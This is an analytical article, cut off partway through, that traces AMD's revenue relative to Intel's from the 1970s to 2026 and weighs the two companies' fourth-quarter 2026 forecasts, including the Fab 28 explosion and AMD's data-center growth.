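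Owning factories can also help Intel financially, because it keeps any savings from lower manufacturing costs, while AMD benefits from TSMC's savings only if TSMC lowers its prices. Since the first quarter, Intel has reportedly cut manufacturing costs by about 15 percent on Intel 3 and about 40 percent on 18A, its newer process. Over the same period, chips made on 18A grew from less than 5 percent of Intel's PC processor revenue to about a third. The foundry's loss was $236 million smaller than in the second quarter, which suggests that the savings are beginning to improve profit, although they did not change Intel's revenue.

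Revenue also doesn't measure how many chips a company sells. Shipments of Core Series 3, Intel's processor line for cheaper PCs, rose about 70 percent from the second quarter, while the PC group's revenue fell 9 percent. One large accelerator can bring a chipmaker more revenue than the processors in dozens of inexpensive laptops. AMD's sales are shifting toward accelerators and complete racks, and its revenue from a rack includes the full price of parts AMD buys from other companies, even if it earns little on them.

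## How AMD's revenue caught up with Intel's, 1969 to 2026

Former employees of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Silicon Valley chipmaker, founded Intel in 1968 and AMD in 1969. AMD's fourth-quarter forecast would put its revenue ahead of Intel's "for the first time in history", according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar's *AMD says it will outsell Intel for the first time* (2026) makes the same claim. The historical record supports it, although most of the evidence for the 1970s and 1980s is annual rather than quarterly.

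| Year | Intel's revenue | AMD's revenue | AMD's as a share of Intel's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1973 | $66 million | $26 million | 40% |
| 1984 | $1.6 billion | $0.9 billion | 57% |
| 1990 | $3.9 billion | $1.1 billion | 27% |
| 1995 | $16.2 billion | $2.4 billion | 15% |
| 2000 | $33.7 billion | $4.6 billion | 14% |
| 2005 | $38.8 billion | $5.8 billion | 15% |
| 2011 | $54.0 billion | $6.6 billion | 12% |
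| 2015 | $55.4 billion | $4.0 billion | 7% |
| 2018 | $70.8 billion | $6.5 billion | 9% |
| 2021 | $79.0 billion | $16.4 billion | 21% |
| 2023 | $54.2 billion | $22.7 billion | 42% |
| 2025 | $52.9 billion | $34.6 billion | 66% |

AMD's fiscal year ended in March until 1987, so the rows for 1973 and 1984 compare Intel's calendar year with the AMD year that ended the following March.

### Whether it would be the first time

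Annual totals rule out an earlier AMD lead for most of the period. In every year from 1993 to 2021, AMD's full-year revenue was lower than Intel's revenue in its weakest quarter of that year. Since the start of 2022, AMD's quarterly revenue has ranged from 32 to 81 percent of Intel's.

Before 1993, AMD came closest to matching Intel's revenue in fiscal 1985, when it had revenue of $931.1 million, according to *Advanced Micro Devices*, a page in Fortune's Fortune 500 archive. Intel's 1984 revenue of $1.6 billion averaged about $407 million a quarter, so AMD would have needed to make 44 percent of its annual sales in one quarter to match it. Intel's revenue fell 16 percent in 1985, to an average of about $340 million a quarter, but that was still far above AMD's fiscal 1985 average of $233 million. These averages can't rule out a single quarter in which AMD matched Intel, but nothing in either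 company's history suggests one.

Intel was also well ahead in the early 1970s. Intel had revenue of $4.2 million in 1970, while AMD had made no sales by May of that year, according to *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc*, a company history published in 2000. By 1974, Intel averaged about $33 million in sales a quarter, more than AMD had sold in its whole fiscal year to March 1974.

Readers can check each quarter online back to the mid-1990s in the Securities and Exchange Commission's electronic archive, which includes the annual reports that AMD filed in March 1994 and Intel (1996) filed two years later. For older quarters, the San José Public Library holds AMD's quarterly reports on paper for 1973 to 1992, and Intel printed a quarterly summary in its 1974 annual report.

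AMD and Intel initially counted sales differently. AMD and most other chipmakers recorded a sale when they shipped chips to a distributor, even though the distributor could return them. Intel waited until the distributor had resold them, according to Skornia (1984), in *A Case Study In Realizing The American Dream*, a history of AMD's first fifteen years by its former general counsel. The rest of the industry stopped recording sales at shipment after the 1974–75 recession, when distributors returned chips in large numbers. AMD's earliest reported revenue was much lower than Intel's, even though AMD's method inflated it by comparison.

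### A licensed maker of Intel's designs

AMD began as a second source, making chips that other companies had designed. Customers liked having a second supplier because trouble at a single supplier's factory could stop their own production. AMD entered the microprocessor market in 1975 with a reverse-engineered copy of Intel's 8080, and the two companies signed a cross-license agreement in 1976.

Laws (2019), who worked at AMD at the time, writes in *It's a Good Year for Asparagus* that AMD at one point sold more units of its improved 8080 than Intel sold of the original. But Intel was much larger overall. Its annual revenue passed $100 million in 1974 and reached $226 million in 1976. AMD's annual revenue first reached $100 million in 1978.

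AMD's best chance to catch up came from IBM, which chose Intel's 8088 processor for its personal computer and wanted a reliable second supplier. AMD and Intel signed a technology exchange agreement in 1982. Skornia reports that Intel shipped 1.1 million 8088s in the last quarter of 1983 and AMD shipped 260,000. In the next quarter, Intel shipped 1.2 million and AMD 475,000, which raised AMD's share of the two companies' combined shipments from 19 to 28 percent.

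In the first half of its 1985 fiscal year, AMD sold about $90 million of 8088s and EPROMs, a type of memory chip it also made under the agreement. That was almost a fifth of its sales for those six months, assuming sales were spread evenly over the year. In 1984, AMD announced that it intended to be the largest US-based maker of integrated circuits by the end of the decade, which would have meant passing Intel.

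Demand for chips collapsed near the end of 1984, and AMD lost ground once the market recovered. Japanese companies came to dominate memory chips, which had been one of AMD's main businesses, and Intel declined to share the design of its next important processor, the 80386. AMD began arbitration in 1987 but didn't release its own version, the Am386, until March 1991. It won the arbitration in 1992. The Am386 family brought in about 17 percent of AMD's revenue in 1993, or roughly $280 million, but by then most computer makers were moving to the next generation, the 486.

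Intel benefited greatly from being the only supplier of each new PC processor for several years. Its annual revenue rose almost twelvefold between 1985 and 1995, while AMD's grew to 2.6 times its fiscal 1985 level. In the last quarter of 1995, AMD sold $593 million of products, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Intel's revenue grew about 41 percent in 1995 as a whole.

### The Opteron years and the low point in 2015

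AMD had better processors than Intel twice in the following decade, but neither lead changed the revenue ratio much. In 1999 it released the Athlon, a PC processor that competed with Intel's fastest. Tech Monitor reports that AMD's sales rose 63 percent in 2000 to a record $4.6 billion. That was still 14 percent of Intel's sales, and by 2002 AMD's had dropped to $2.7 billion.

In 2003, AMD introduced Opteron, a server processor that could run 64-bit software, which can use much more memory, and still run older x86 programs at full speed. Intel had been steering customers who wanted 64-bit servers toward Itanium, which used a different instruction set. Intel later adopted AMD's approach for its Xeon server processors. By 2006, AMD was selling about a quarter of all x86 server processors.

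AMD (2005) reported that its 2004 sales rose 42 percent to $5 billion, but its microprocessor sales rose only 29 percent. Much of the remaining growth came from flash memory, which keeps data without power. In the third quarter of 2005, AMD (2005) reported that microprocessor sales grew 44 percent and total revenue reached a record $1.523 billion. Intel (2006) reported revenue of $10.2 billion for the next quarter, which was disappointing for Intel but still almost seven times AMD's third-quarter revenue.

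The effect was small partly because servers were a minor part of AMD's sales. AMD also accused Intel of paying computer makers to avoid AMD's chips. Intel denied breaking the law, and in 2009 it paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle their disputes. It is hard to say how much revenue AMD lost because of the alleged payments, since its limited factory capacity would have kept it from supplying most of the market anyway.

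Intel regained the technical lead with its Core processors in 2006. That year, AMD took on heavy debt to buy ATI, a maker of graphics chips, for $5.4 billion. In 2009 it spun off its factories as a new company, GlobalFoundries, partly because it could not afford the next generation of equipment. Its 2011 processor design, Bulldozer, was slower than Intel's at many ordinary tasks. AMD's Instinct accelerators later grew out of ATI's graphics technology, but for years the purchase looked like a mistake.

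Intel had record revenue of $54 billion in 2011, according to its *2011 Annual Report*. AMD's revenue fell 39 percent over the next four years, to $4 billion in 2015. In the first quarter of 2016, AMD's revenue was $832 million, about 6 percent of Intel's $13.7 billion.

### Zen and Intel's manufacturing delays

AMD's recovery began with Zen, a processor design it developed from scratch. AMD began selling Zen-based Ryzen chips for PCs in March 2017 and EPYC chips for servers that June. Zen did about 50 percent more work per clock cycle than AMD's previous design. EPYC processors also combined several small pieces of silicon, which cost less to make than one large piece because a manufacturing defect ruins less silicon.

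Better products took several years to produce much revenue, partly because server customers test a new supplier's processors for months before they order many. AMD's sales in 2018 were $6.48 billion, slightly less than in 2011. Revenue rose to $9.8 billion in 2020 and $16.4 billion in 2021, helped by pandemic demand for PCs and by new PlayStation and Xbox consoles.

Intel's manufacturing problems gave AMD more time to catch up. Chipmakers name each new manufacturing process after a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers for denser and usually more efficient chips. Intel had planned to ship 10-nanometer processors around 2016, but its factories produced too many defective ones, and it did not ship them in volume until 2019. Its 10-nanometer server chips followed in 2021. AMD had moved in 2019 to TSMC's 7-nanometer process, which was roughly equivalent to Intel's 10-nanometer one. In July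 2020, Intel announced that its next process was also late.

Despite these delays, Intel's revenue rose every year from 2016 to 2021, because demand from cloud companies and then from people working at home was strong enough to sell chips made on older processes. Its operating margin was already falling when revenue peaked at $79.0 billion in 2021. Revenue grew only 1 percent that year, and the margin fell from 30.4 to 24.6 percent.

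### Quarter by quarter since 2022

The amounts below are in billions of dollars, and the percentages come from unrounded figures where the companies published them. Intel's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 is calculated from its second-quarter revenue, which grew 18.79 percent from the first quarter according to the investment site INDmoney.

| Quarter | AMD | Intel | AMD's as a share of Intel's |
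| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2022 | 5.9 | 18.4 | 32% |
| Q2 2022 | 6.6 | 15.3 | 43% |
| Q3 2022 | 5.6 | 15.3 | 36% |
| Q4 2022 | 5.6 | 14.0 | 40% |
| Q1 2023 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 46% |
| Q2 2023 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 41% |
| Q3 2023 | 5.8 | 14.2 | 41% |
| Q4 2023 | 6.2 | 15.4 | 40% |
| Q1 2024 | 5.5 | 12.7 | 43% |
| Q2 2024 | 5.8 | 12.8 | 45% |
| Q3 2024 | 6.8 | 13.3 | 51% |
| Q4 2024 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 54% |
| Q1 2025 | 7.4 | 12.7 | 59% |
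| Q2 2025 | 7.7 | 12.9 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 68% |
| Q4 2025 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 75% |
| Q1 2026 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 76% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 72% |
| Q3 2026 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 81% |

AMD did not get back to the 57 percent of its fiscal year 1985 until the first quarter of 2025, forty years later.

In 2022 and 2023, AMD gained on Intel mainly because Intel was shrinking. PC sales dropped sharply after the pandemic, and computer makers used up chips they had already bought. This hurt both companies, but Intel more, because it depended more on PCs. In 2023, AMD's revenue fell 4 percent, from $23.6 billion to $22.7 billion, while Intel's fell 14 percent, so AMD's revenue rose from 37 to 42 percent of Intel's.

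From 2024 on, AMD gained on Intel mostly through its own growth. In December 2023 it launched the Instinct MI300X, its first accelerator to sell in large numbers for AI work. AMD reported that data center revenue rose 69 percent in the fourth quarter of 2024, to $3.9 billion, and attributed the increase mainly to Instinct accelerators, along with growth in EPYC processors. AMD (2025) reported that total revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was 36 percent higher than a year earlier.

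AMD's annual revenue grew by $12 billion between 2023 and 2025. About $10 billion of that came from data centers, where revenue rose from $6.5 billion to $16.6 billion. PC and gaming chip revenue rose by almost $4 billion, while embedded chip revenue fell by nearly $2 billion. The data center growth came partly from AI and partly from server customers that AMD was taking from Intel with its EPYC processors.

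Sales to China made AMD's progress toward matching Intel's revenue look slightly smoother than it was at the end of 2025. AMD's fourth-quarter revenue included about $390 million from sales of the MI308 accelerator to China. Without those sales, AMD's revenue would have been 72 percent of Intel's rather than 75 percent. AMD expected only about $100 million from them in the next quarter.

AMD has hardly narrowed the gap in dollars during 2026. Intel's lead was $3.4 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, $4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $3.1 billion in the third. On that trend, AMD would not pass Intel in the fourth quarter. The expected lead assumes that AMD adds about $3.6 billion in one quarter, almost twice the $1.8 billion it added in the third, while Intel's sales fall.

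Intel's revenue for all of 2026 will almost certainly be higher than AMD's. If AMD's fourth-quarter revenue is $17 billion and Intel's is $15.5 billion, the midpoint of its forecast range, AMD's total for the year will be about $52 billion and Intel's about $62 billion.

### Intel's losses and its return to growth

Intel lost $16.6 billion in the third quarter of 2024, more than its revenue of $13.3 billion. Most of the loss came from accounting charges, including reductions in the recorded value of factory equipment and of tax benefits that Intel no longer expected to use. Chief executive Pat Gelsinger left that December, and Lip-Bu Tan replaced him in March 2025.

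The restructuring that Gelsinger began and Tan extended cut Intel's workforce from 108,900 to 85,100 in a year, 24/7 Wall St. reports. By the third quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on research, sales and administration had fallen 20 percent from a year earlier, to $4.4 billion. The cuts improved Intel's profits but did not increase its revenue, which was $52.9 billion in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Fourth-quarter revenue was down 4 percent.

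Intel's revenue began growing again in 2026, when AI companies started buying many more server CPUs. Its first-quarter revenue was about $13.6 billion, above its forecast of $11.7 billion to $12.7 billion. Revenue rose 25 percent from a year earlier in the second quarter and 21 percent in the third. AMD gained on Intel in 2022 and 2023 while Intel's revenue was falling, but is now trying to pass it while Intel is growing quickly by its own recent standards.

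Even so, Intel has mostly been regaining revenue it had lost. Its data center group had revenue of $7.3 billion in both the fourth quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2026, though the comparison is only approximate because Intel changed which businesses the group includes. AMD's data center revenue increased about sevenfold over the same period.

### Earlier leads in data center revenue and market value

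According to figures published at the time, AMD's data center revenue first passed Intel's in the third quarter of 2024, at $3.5 billion to $3.3 billion. But at the start of 2025, Intel moved part of its networking business into its data center segment and restated its earlier figures to match, which put Intel ahead for that quarter.

That change explains why two sources give very different growth rates for Intel's data center segment in the fourth quarter of 2025. OpenCapital, a financial data site, gives revenue of $4.7 billion and growth of 39.9 percent, while 24/7 Wall St. gives growth of 9 percent. OpenCapital's rate fits the roughly $3.4 billion that Intel originally reported for the fourth quarter of 2024. The 9 percent rate implies about $4.3 billion for that earlier quarter, which includes the networking products. AMD's data center revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024 was $3.9 billion,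 so AMD was ahead under Intel's old definition and behind under the new one.

Under the current definition, AMD's data center revenue first exceeded Intel's in the third quarter of 2025, at $4.3 billion to $4.1 billion. Earlier that year, US export controls had stopped sales of the MI308 to China and held AMD's data center revenue down to $3.2 billion in the second quarter. AMD's lead grew to about $0.7 billion in the fourth quarter, but Intel was still slightly ahead for the full year, at about $16.9 billion to $16.6 billion.

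AMD passed Intel in market value (the total price of a company's shares) much earlier, though only briefly, in February 2022, the month it bought the chipmaker Xilinx. AMD paid with new shares then worth almost $50 billion, which immediately increased its market value. AMD's revenue that quarter was about a third of Intel's, but investors expected years of further growth at AMD and decline at Intel.

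### How much of the change came from buying and selling businesses

Xilinx makes field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that a customer can rewire electronically after buying them. They suit telecoms equipment, aircraft and other products that sell in numbers too small to justify a custom chip. Xilinx had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2021. AMD completed the purchase on 14 February 2022, partway through the first quarter, and Xilinx contributed $559 million of AMD's $5.9 billion revenue for that quarter.

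Most of Xilinx's products are in AMD's Embedded segment. The segment's revenue rose from about $0.2 billion in 2021 to $5.3 billion in 2023, then fell to $3.5 billion in 2025 as customers used up their stocks of chips. Xilinx therefore helps explain why AMD's revenue jumped from 21 percent of Intel's in 2021 to 37 percent in 2022, but it slowed AMD's growth after 2023.

AMD bought the server manufacturer ZT Systems in 2025, but excluded the sales of ZT's manufacturing business from its reported revenue. It treated that business as a discontinued operation until it sold it.

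Intel, by contrast, reduced its revenue by selling businesses. In December 2021, it completed the main part of the sale of its flash-memory business to the South Korean company SK hynix. Intel's 2021 revenue was $79.0 billion under GAAP and $74.7 billion without the memory business, which had therefore brought in about $4.3 billion. Intel's revenue fell 20 percent in 2022, but only 16 percent if memory is excluded from the 2021 total.

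The Altera sale affected Intel's revenue much less. Intel bought Altera, Xilinx's main rival in FPGAs, for $16.7 billion in 2015. It announced on 14 April 2025 that the private equity firm Silver Lake would invest in Altera, and it stopped counting Altera's revenue once the sale closed that September. Altera's revenue was $816 million in the first half of 2025, or about $0.4 billion a quarter.

If each company's 2021 revenue had covered the businesses it covers today, AMD's would have been about $20.1 billion, including Xilinx, and Intel's about $72.8 billion, excluding memory and Altera. AMD's revenue would then have been 28 percent of Intel's instead of 21 percent. The companies' purchases and sales therefore account for part of the gap AMD closed, but without them AMD would still have had to more than triple its revenue relative to Intel's.

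In the last quarter of 2021, Intel's revenue was $20.5 billion and AMD's was $4.8 billion, a gap of $15.7 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, the gap had shrunk by $12.6 billion. About two-thirds of the reduction came from AMD's higher revenue and one-third from Intel's lower revenue. Xilinx, flash memory and Altera account for roughly $2.5 billion, or a fifth of the reduction. The rest came from the businesses each company kept.

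AMD's revenue already includes Xilinx, and by the end of 2025 Intel's no longer included memory or Altera. With those businesses counted this way, Intel's revenue still exceeded AMD's by more than $3 billion in every quarter through the third of 2026, so these deals do not mean that AMD should have passed Intel earlier.

However, the deals could account for all of AMD's expected fourth-quarter lead. If embedded revenue stays at its third-quarter level of $1.1 billion, AMD's forecast without that segment is about $15.9 billion. Intel's midpoint would also be about $15.9 billion if it still counted Altera at its early 2025 rate. Adding back the memory business at its 2021 rate of $1.1 billion a quarter would raise Intel to about $17 billion, ahead of AMD. AMD would then need at least one more quarter of strong growth to pass Intel, and perhaps longer if higher memory prices have increased the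 memory business's sales since 2021.

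## The two companies' forecasts for the fourth quarter

AMD forecast revenue of $17 billion, plus or minus 3 percent, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Forecasts $17 Billion Quarter as Data-Center Growth Counters PC Slump* (2026). That is $510 million either way, or a range of $16.49 billion to $17.51 billion. AMD's margin for each of the three previous quarters was $300 million. The new margin is larger in dollars but not unusually large for the size of the forecast, since $300 million was 3.1 percent of the $9.8 billion AMD forecast for the first quarter.

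The midpoint of AMD's forecast is 27 percent above third-quarter revenue and 66 percent above revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Forecasts 66% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth on Data Center Demand* (2026). The 27 percent increase is ambitious compared with AMD's three earlier forecasts for 2026, which were for a 5 percent fall in the first quarter, a 9 percent rise in the second and a 13 percent rise in the third.

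AMD expects a non-GAAP gross margin of about 55 percent, one point lower than in the third quarter. That margin on $17 billion of revenue would yield a gross profit of about $9.4 billion, up from $7.5 billion. AMD would keep roughly half of the additional revenue as gross profit.

Nearly all of the increase has to come from data centers. AMD's other businesses brought in about $4.8 billion in both the second and third quarters. If they bring in the same amount again, Data Center revenue must reach about $12.2 billion, 42 percent more than in the third quarter. If AMD's PC chip revenue instead fell by a fifth, as Intel expects its own to, Data Center revenue would have to reach about $12.8 billion.

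AMD expects data center AI to overtake server CPUs during the quarter. To do so, data center AI would have to supply at least about half of the segment's growth, so the forecast relies heavily on AMD's newest accelerators and racks. AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, said in August that she expected data center sales to accelerate in the second half of the year.

Intel forecasts revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion. The midpoint, $15.5 billion, is 6 percent below its third-quarter revenue and 13 percent above its fourth-quarter revenue a year earlier. Intel expects non-GAAP earnings of $0.25 a share, down from $0.52 in the third quarter, and GAAP earnings of $0.10 a share, down from $0.60. It forecasts a gross margin of 38 percent (non-GAAP) or 37.1 percent (GAAP), Blackwood reports.

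At the GAAP margin, Intel's gross profit would fall from $7.1 billion to about $5.8 billion. This drop of more than $1.3 billion is larger than the $1 billion drop in revenue, so Intel's production costs would have to rise. On the non-GAAP measure, AMD's forecast implies about $3.5 billion more gross profit than Intel's, although its revenue forecast is only $1.5 billion higher.

### A swing of $4.6 billion in one quarter

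The two ranges don't overlap. AMD's lowest figure, $16.49 billion, is $0.49 billion above Intel's highest, and AMD's largest lead within the ranges would be $2.51 billion. In the table, amounts are in billions of dollars, and a minus sign in the last column means Intel is ahead.

| | AMD | Intel | AMD's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter, reported | 13.38 | 16.51 | −3.13 |
| Fourth quarter, midpoint of forecast | 17.00 | 15.50 | 1.50 |
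| Change | +3.62 | −1.01 | +4.63 |

AMD's growth accounts for 78 percent of the expected change in the revenue gap between the two companies. At the midpoint of its forecast, AMD would lead by $0.49 billion even if Intel's revenue stayed at $16.51 billion. Intel's expected decline alone would still leave it $2.1 billion ahead if AMD's revenue stayed at $13.38 billion.

Intel's expected decline gives AMD room for error. If Intel's revenue held steady instead, AMD would finish about $20 million behind at the bottom of its own forecast range. To match the midpoint of Intel's forecast, AMD has to grow 16 percent from the third quarter, the same rate as in the quarter before.

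### Why Intel expects PC sales to fall

Intel expects revenue from its PC segment to fall 20 percent from the third quarter to the fourth, according to Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026). The segment's third-quarter revenue was $8.1 billion, so its revenue would fall by about $1.6 billion, more than the $1 billion drop in Intel's total revenue at the midpoint of its forecast.

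The main cause is a shortage of memory chips. AI data centers are using so much memory that PC makers have to pay more for what is left, and higher PC prices put off buyers. Intel expects the PC market to shrink by 12 percent in 2026 and by another 10 percent by 2027, which would leave it about a fifth smaller than in 2025 (Kitson, 2026, *Intel beats quarterly expectations, but shares plunge on gloomy outlook*). Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told Bloomberg that memory prices could cause serious problems for the whole industry in 2027.

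A fall in revenue from the third quarter to the fourth is unusual for Intel. The last one was in 2022, during the PC slump that followed the pandemic.

A 20 percent drop in one quarter is also much steeper than the decline Intel expects in the PC market. Intel's revenue measures sell-in (sales to computer makers and distributors), so one likely explanation is that computer makers are using up processors they already have instead of ordering more. Intel's fourth-quarter revenue would then understate demand for PCs, and some orders would return once the stocks ran out.

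AMD sells to the same computer makers, but PC chips were only 22 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, against 49 percent for Intel's PC segment. A 20 percent fall in PC revenue would cost Intel about 10 percent of its total revenue and AMD about 4 percent. The AI boom is hurting both companies' PC businesses by raising memory prices, but it is also increasing demand for their server chips. AMD gains more because its data center business is already much larger than its PC business.

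### Server chips that Intel cannot make fast enough

Intel's server business, by contrast, has too little supply. Kitson reports that, besides the low output on Intel 3 and the lack of substrates, Tan blamed shortages of essential raw materials and the closure of a factory in Israel.

Intel's forecast shows how much these limits matter. If PC revenue falls to about $6.5 billion, Intel needs about $9 billion from its other businesses to reach the midpoint of its forecast, $0.6 billion more than in the third quarter. Revenue outside PCs grew by about $1.2 billion in the third quarter, so Intel expects only half as much growth where demand is strongest. At the bottom of Intel's range, revenue outside PCs would hardly grow, and at the top it would grow by about $1.1 billion.

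Weak PC demand might eventually help Intel, because it makes PC and server processors on some of the same equipment and could switch part of it to Xeon. But switching can't add much to fourth-quarter revenue, because most of the processors Intel can sell by 26 December were already in production when it published its forecast.

### The explosion at Fab 28

On 14 October, the neck of a gas cylinder exploded while workers were unloading the cylinder from a truck at Fab 28, Intel's chip factory in Kiryat Gat in southern Israel. The explosion killed two workers and injured a third. It happened on the 18th day of Intel's fourth quarter, so the company's third-quarter accounts include none of the resulting losses.

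Two days later, Intel had still not said whether the accident had affected production, according to *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast* (Hsiao, 2026). The factory uses Intel 7, a refined version of Intel's long-delayed 10-nanometer process, and Intel 7 capacity was already short. Intel makes several generations of laptop processors there, as well as two older generations of Xeon (Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids).

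Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said on the company's 29 October earnings call that the factory had been shut for about two weeks and that he expected production to restart by the end of that week. He estimated that the shutdown would reduce fourth-quarter revenue by about $300 million. The lost revenue for that quarter and the first quarter of 2027 totals about $600 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown*.

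The loss continues into 2027 because a chip factory can't simply resume where it stopped. Silicon discs called wafers go through hundreds of steps to become chips, and some spoil if they sit too long between steps. Zinsner said Intel was still working out which wafers in the factory it could use, and he called the estimate preliminary.

Intel also expects the shutdown to lower its fourth-quarter gross margin by two percentage points, roughly a third of the total expected drop. That is about $0.3 billion at the midpoint of its revenue forecast. The shutdown helps explain why gross profit would fall by more than revenue. The factory's building, equipment and staff cost nearly as much during a shutdown as during normal production, and Intel has to write off any ruined wafers.

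Tom's Hardware describes the lost output as server processors, while Globes stresses that the factory is also important for laptops. Most of the lost revenue probably comes from servers, because Intel has more orders for its Xeon server processors than it can fill. PC makers are buying fewer processors, so Intel may be able to meet much of their demand from stock.

AMD's forecast would exceed Intel's even without the explosion. Zinsner gave his estimate on the same call as Intel's revenue forecast, so the forecast presumably already includes it. Adding back $300 million would raise Intel's range to between $15.3 billion and $16.3 billion, and the bottom of AMD's range would be $0.19 billion above the top of that range.

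Globes almost certainly misunderstood when it reported that Intel had lowered its fourth-quarter forecast from $17 billion. Intel forecasts one quarter at a time, and its July outlook covered only the third quarter. The $17 billion matches what analysts had expected from Intel, according to both Kitson and Wheatley (2026), in *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance*.

### How accurate earlier forecasts were

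The table compares each company's revenue with its forecast in each of the last seven quarters. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the percentages show how far revenue was above the midpoint of the forecast.

| Quarter | AMD's forecast | AMD's revenue | Above midpoint | Intel's forecast | Intel's revenue | Above midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | 6.8–7.4 | 7.4 | 5% | 11.7–12.7 | 12.7 | 4% |
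| Q2 2025 | 7.1–7.7 | 7.7 | 4% | 11.2–12.4 | 12.9 | 9% |
| Q3 2025 | 8.4–9.0 | 9.2 | 6% | 12.6–13.6 | 13.7 | 4% |
| Q4 2025 | 9.3–9.9 | 10.3 | 7% | 12.8–13.8 | 13.7 | 3% |
| Q1 2026 | 9.5–10.1 | 10.3 | 5% | 11.7–12.7 | 13.6 | 11% |
| Q2 2026 | 10.9–11.5 | 11.5 | 3% | 13.8–14.8 | 16.1 | 13% |
| Q3 2026 | 12.7–13.3 | 13.4 | 3% | 15.8–16.8 | 16.5 | 1% |

Neither company reported revenue below the midpoint of its forecast in any of these quarters. AMD exceeded the top of its range six times, though sometimes by less than $100 million, and Intel did so four times. Both companies evidently choose forecasts they expect to beat, so the midpoints of $17 billion and $15.5 billion are probably too low.

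AMD's results have been more consistent relative to its forecasts than Intel's. AMD's revenue was 3 to 7 percent above the midpoint of its forecast each time, while Intel's was 1 to 13 percent above. AMD's 7 percent came in the fourth quarter of 2025, when it sold $390 million of MI308 chips to China. Without those sales, its revenue would have been about 3 percent above the midpoint and within its forecast range. Intel underestimated its revenue most in the first half of 2026.

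On average, AMD's revenue was 4.6 percent above the midpoint of its forecast, and Intel's was 6.4 percent above. If both companies repeat those averages in the fourth quarter, AMD's revenue will be about $17.8 billion and Intel's about $16.5 billion. AMD's lead would be $1.3 billion, slightly less than the forecasts imply.

The averages don't show how much Intel's results have varied, so it also helps to apply each quarter's results to the current forecasts. For instance, if both companies beat their midpoints by the same percentages as in the first quarter of 2026, AMD would lead by about $0.5 billion. AMD would lead by at least that much in six of the seven cases. In the other case, based on the second quarter of 2026, both companies would have revenue of about $17.5 billion.

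Seven quarters of rising demand for AI hardware are a limited test of the companies' forecasts, however. Both companies missed their forecasts in 2022, when PC sales fell faster than they expected. Intel forecast $18 billion for the second quarter of that year and had revenue of $15.3 billion, a shortfall of 15 percent. AMD forecast $6.7 billion for the third quarter and had revenue of $5.6 billion, a shortfall of 17 percent. If AMD alone missed by that much in the fourth quarter of 2026, Intel would have the higher revenue.

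A further drop in PC demand would now hurt Intel more than AMD. AMD's equivalent risk is in data centers, and its recent forecasting record is of little help in judging that risk because none of its last seven forecasts relied this heavily on a new type of product.

### What would keep Intel ahead

If Intel's revenue is $15.5 billion, AMD can miss the midpoint of its forecast by $1.5 billion, or 9 percent, before it loses the lead. The table shows how this margin changes with Intel's revenue. The second-to-last row assumes that Intel beats its midpoint by its recent average, and the last row assumes that it exceeds the top of its range by $1.3 billion, as it did in the second quarter.

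| Intel's revenue | AMD's growth from Q3 needed for a tie | AMD's revenue relative to $17 billion in a tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $15.0 billion | 12% | $2.0 billion lower |
| $15.5 billion | 16% | $1.5 billion lower |
| $16.0 billion | 20% | $1.0 billion lower |
| $16.5 billion | 23% | $0.5 billion lower |
| $17.3 billion | 29% | $0.3 billion higher |

If AMD reports exactly $17 billion, Intel would have to beat the midpoint of its own forecast by 9.7 percent to match it. Intel beat its midpoint by more than that in two of the last seven quarters, so it could do so again. But its third-quarter revenue was only about 1 percent above the midpoint, and to beat its fourth-quarter forecast by a large margin, Intel would need many more server chips than it expects to have, or a much smaller fall in PC sales than it expects.

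Intel would also catch AMD if both forecasts were off by smaller amounts, with AMD's revenue 4.6 percent below its midpoint and Intel's 4.6 percent above. Intel has often beaten its midpoint by about that much, but AMD hasn't come in below its own in any quarter since the start of 2025.

If AMD falls short of its forecast, late deliveries would be the most likely cause. If Intel reports $15.5 billion, AMD would have to miss about two-fifths of the $3.6 billion it plans to add to lose the lead. Its racks and accelerators go to a few very large customers, so a delay of a few weeks at one or two of them could move a lot of revenue from December to January. AMD also needs enough parts. It added memory to the possible shortages listed in its risk warnings between its February and May results, and limited supply was a central topic of its November earnings call, according to 东方财富网.

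Some delays would only postpone AMD's first revenue lead over Intel. If AMD delivered the late products in January, their revenue would count toward the first quarter of 2027. Intel expects PC demand to stay weak and the Fab 28 shutdown to cost it another $300 million in that quarter.

### When the results are due

Companies rarely revise a forecast between quarterly reports unless they expect to miss it by a wide margin. AMD did so in October 2022, announcing its third-quarter shortfall almost four weeks before its full results. This quarter ends on 26 December, so a similar warning would probably come in the first half of January.

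AMD published each of its last five quarterly reports on the first Tuesday of a month. If it keeps to that pattern, it will publish its fourth-quarter results on 2 February 2027. Intel usually reports on a Thursday about a week earlier, which would be in late January. Investors would then already know how much revenue AMD needs to pass Intel when AMD reports.

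## What AMD and its customers say about the growth to come

Much of the $3.6 billion in revenue AMD has to add in the fourth quarter depends on data center products that it began shipping in volume only in the third quarter. AMD's managers have said much more about these products and about orders for 2027 than most of its customers have.

### Helios, Venice and Helion

A Helios rack holds 72 MI455X accelerators, 18 of AMD's newest server CPUs, and AMD's networking chips, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the press release for the July launch. AI companies use such racks to train models and run them for users. AMD estimates that Helios produces up to 30 percent more tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per dollar than Nvidia's competing Vera Rubin rack. The estimate uses a single AI model and projected prices, so customers' results could be quite different.

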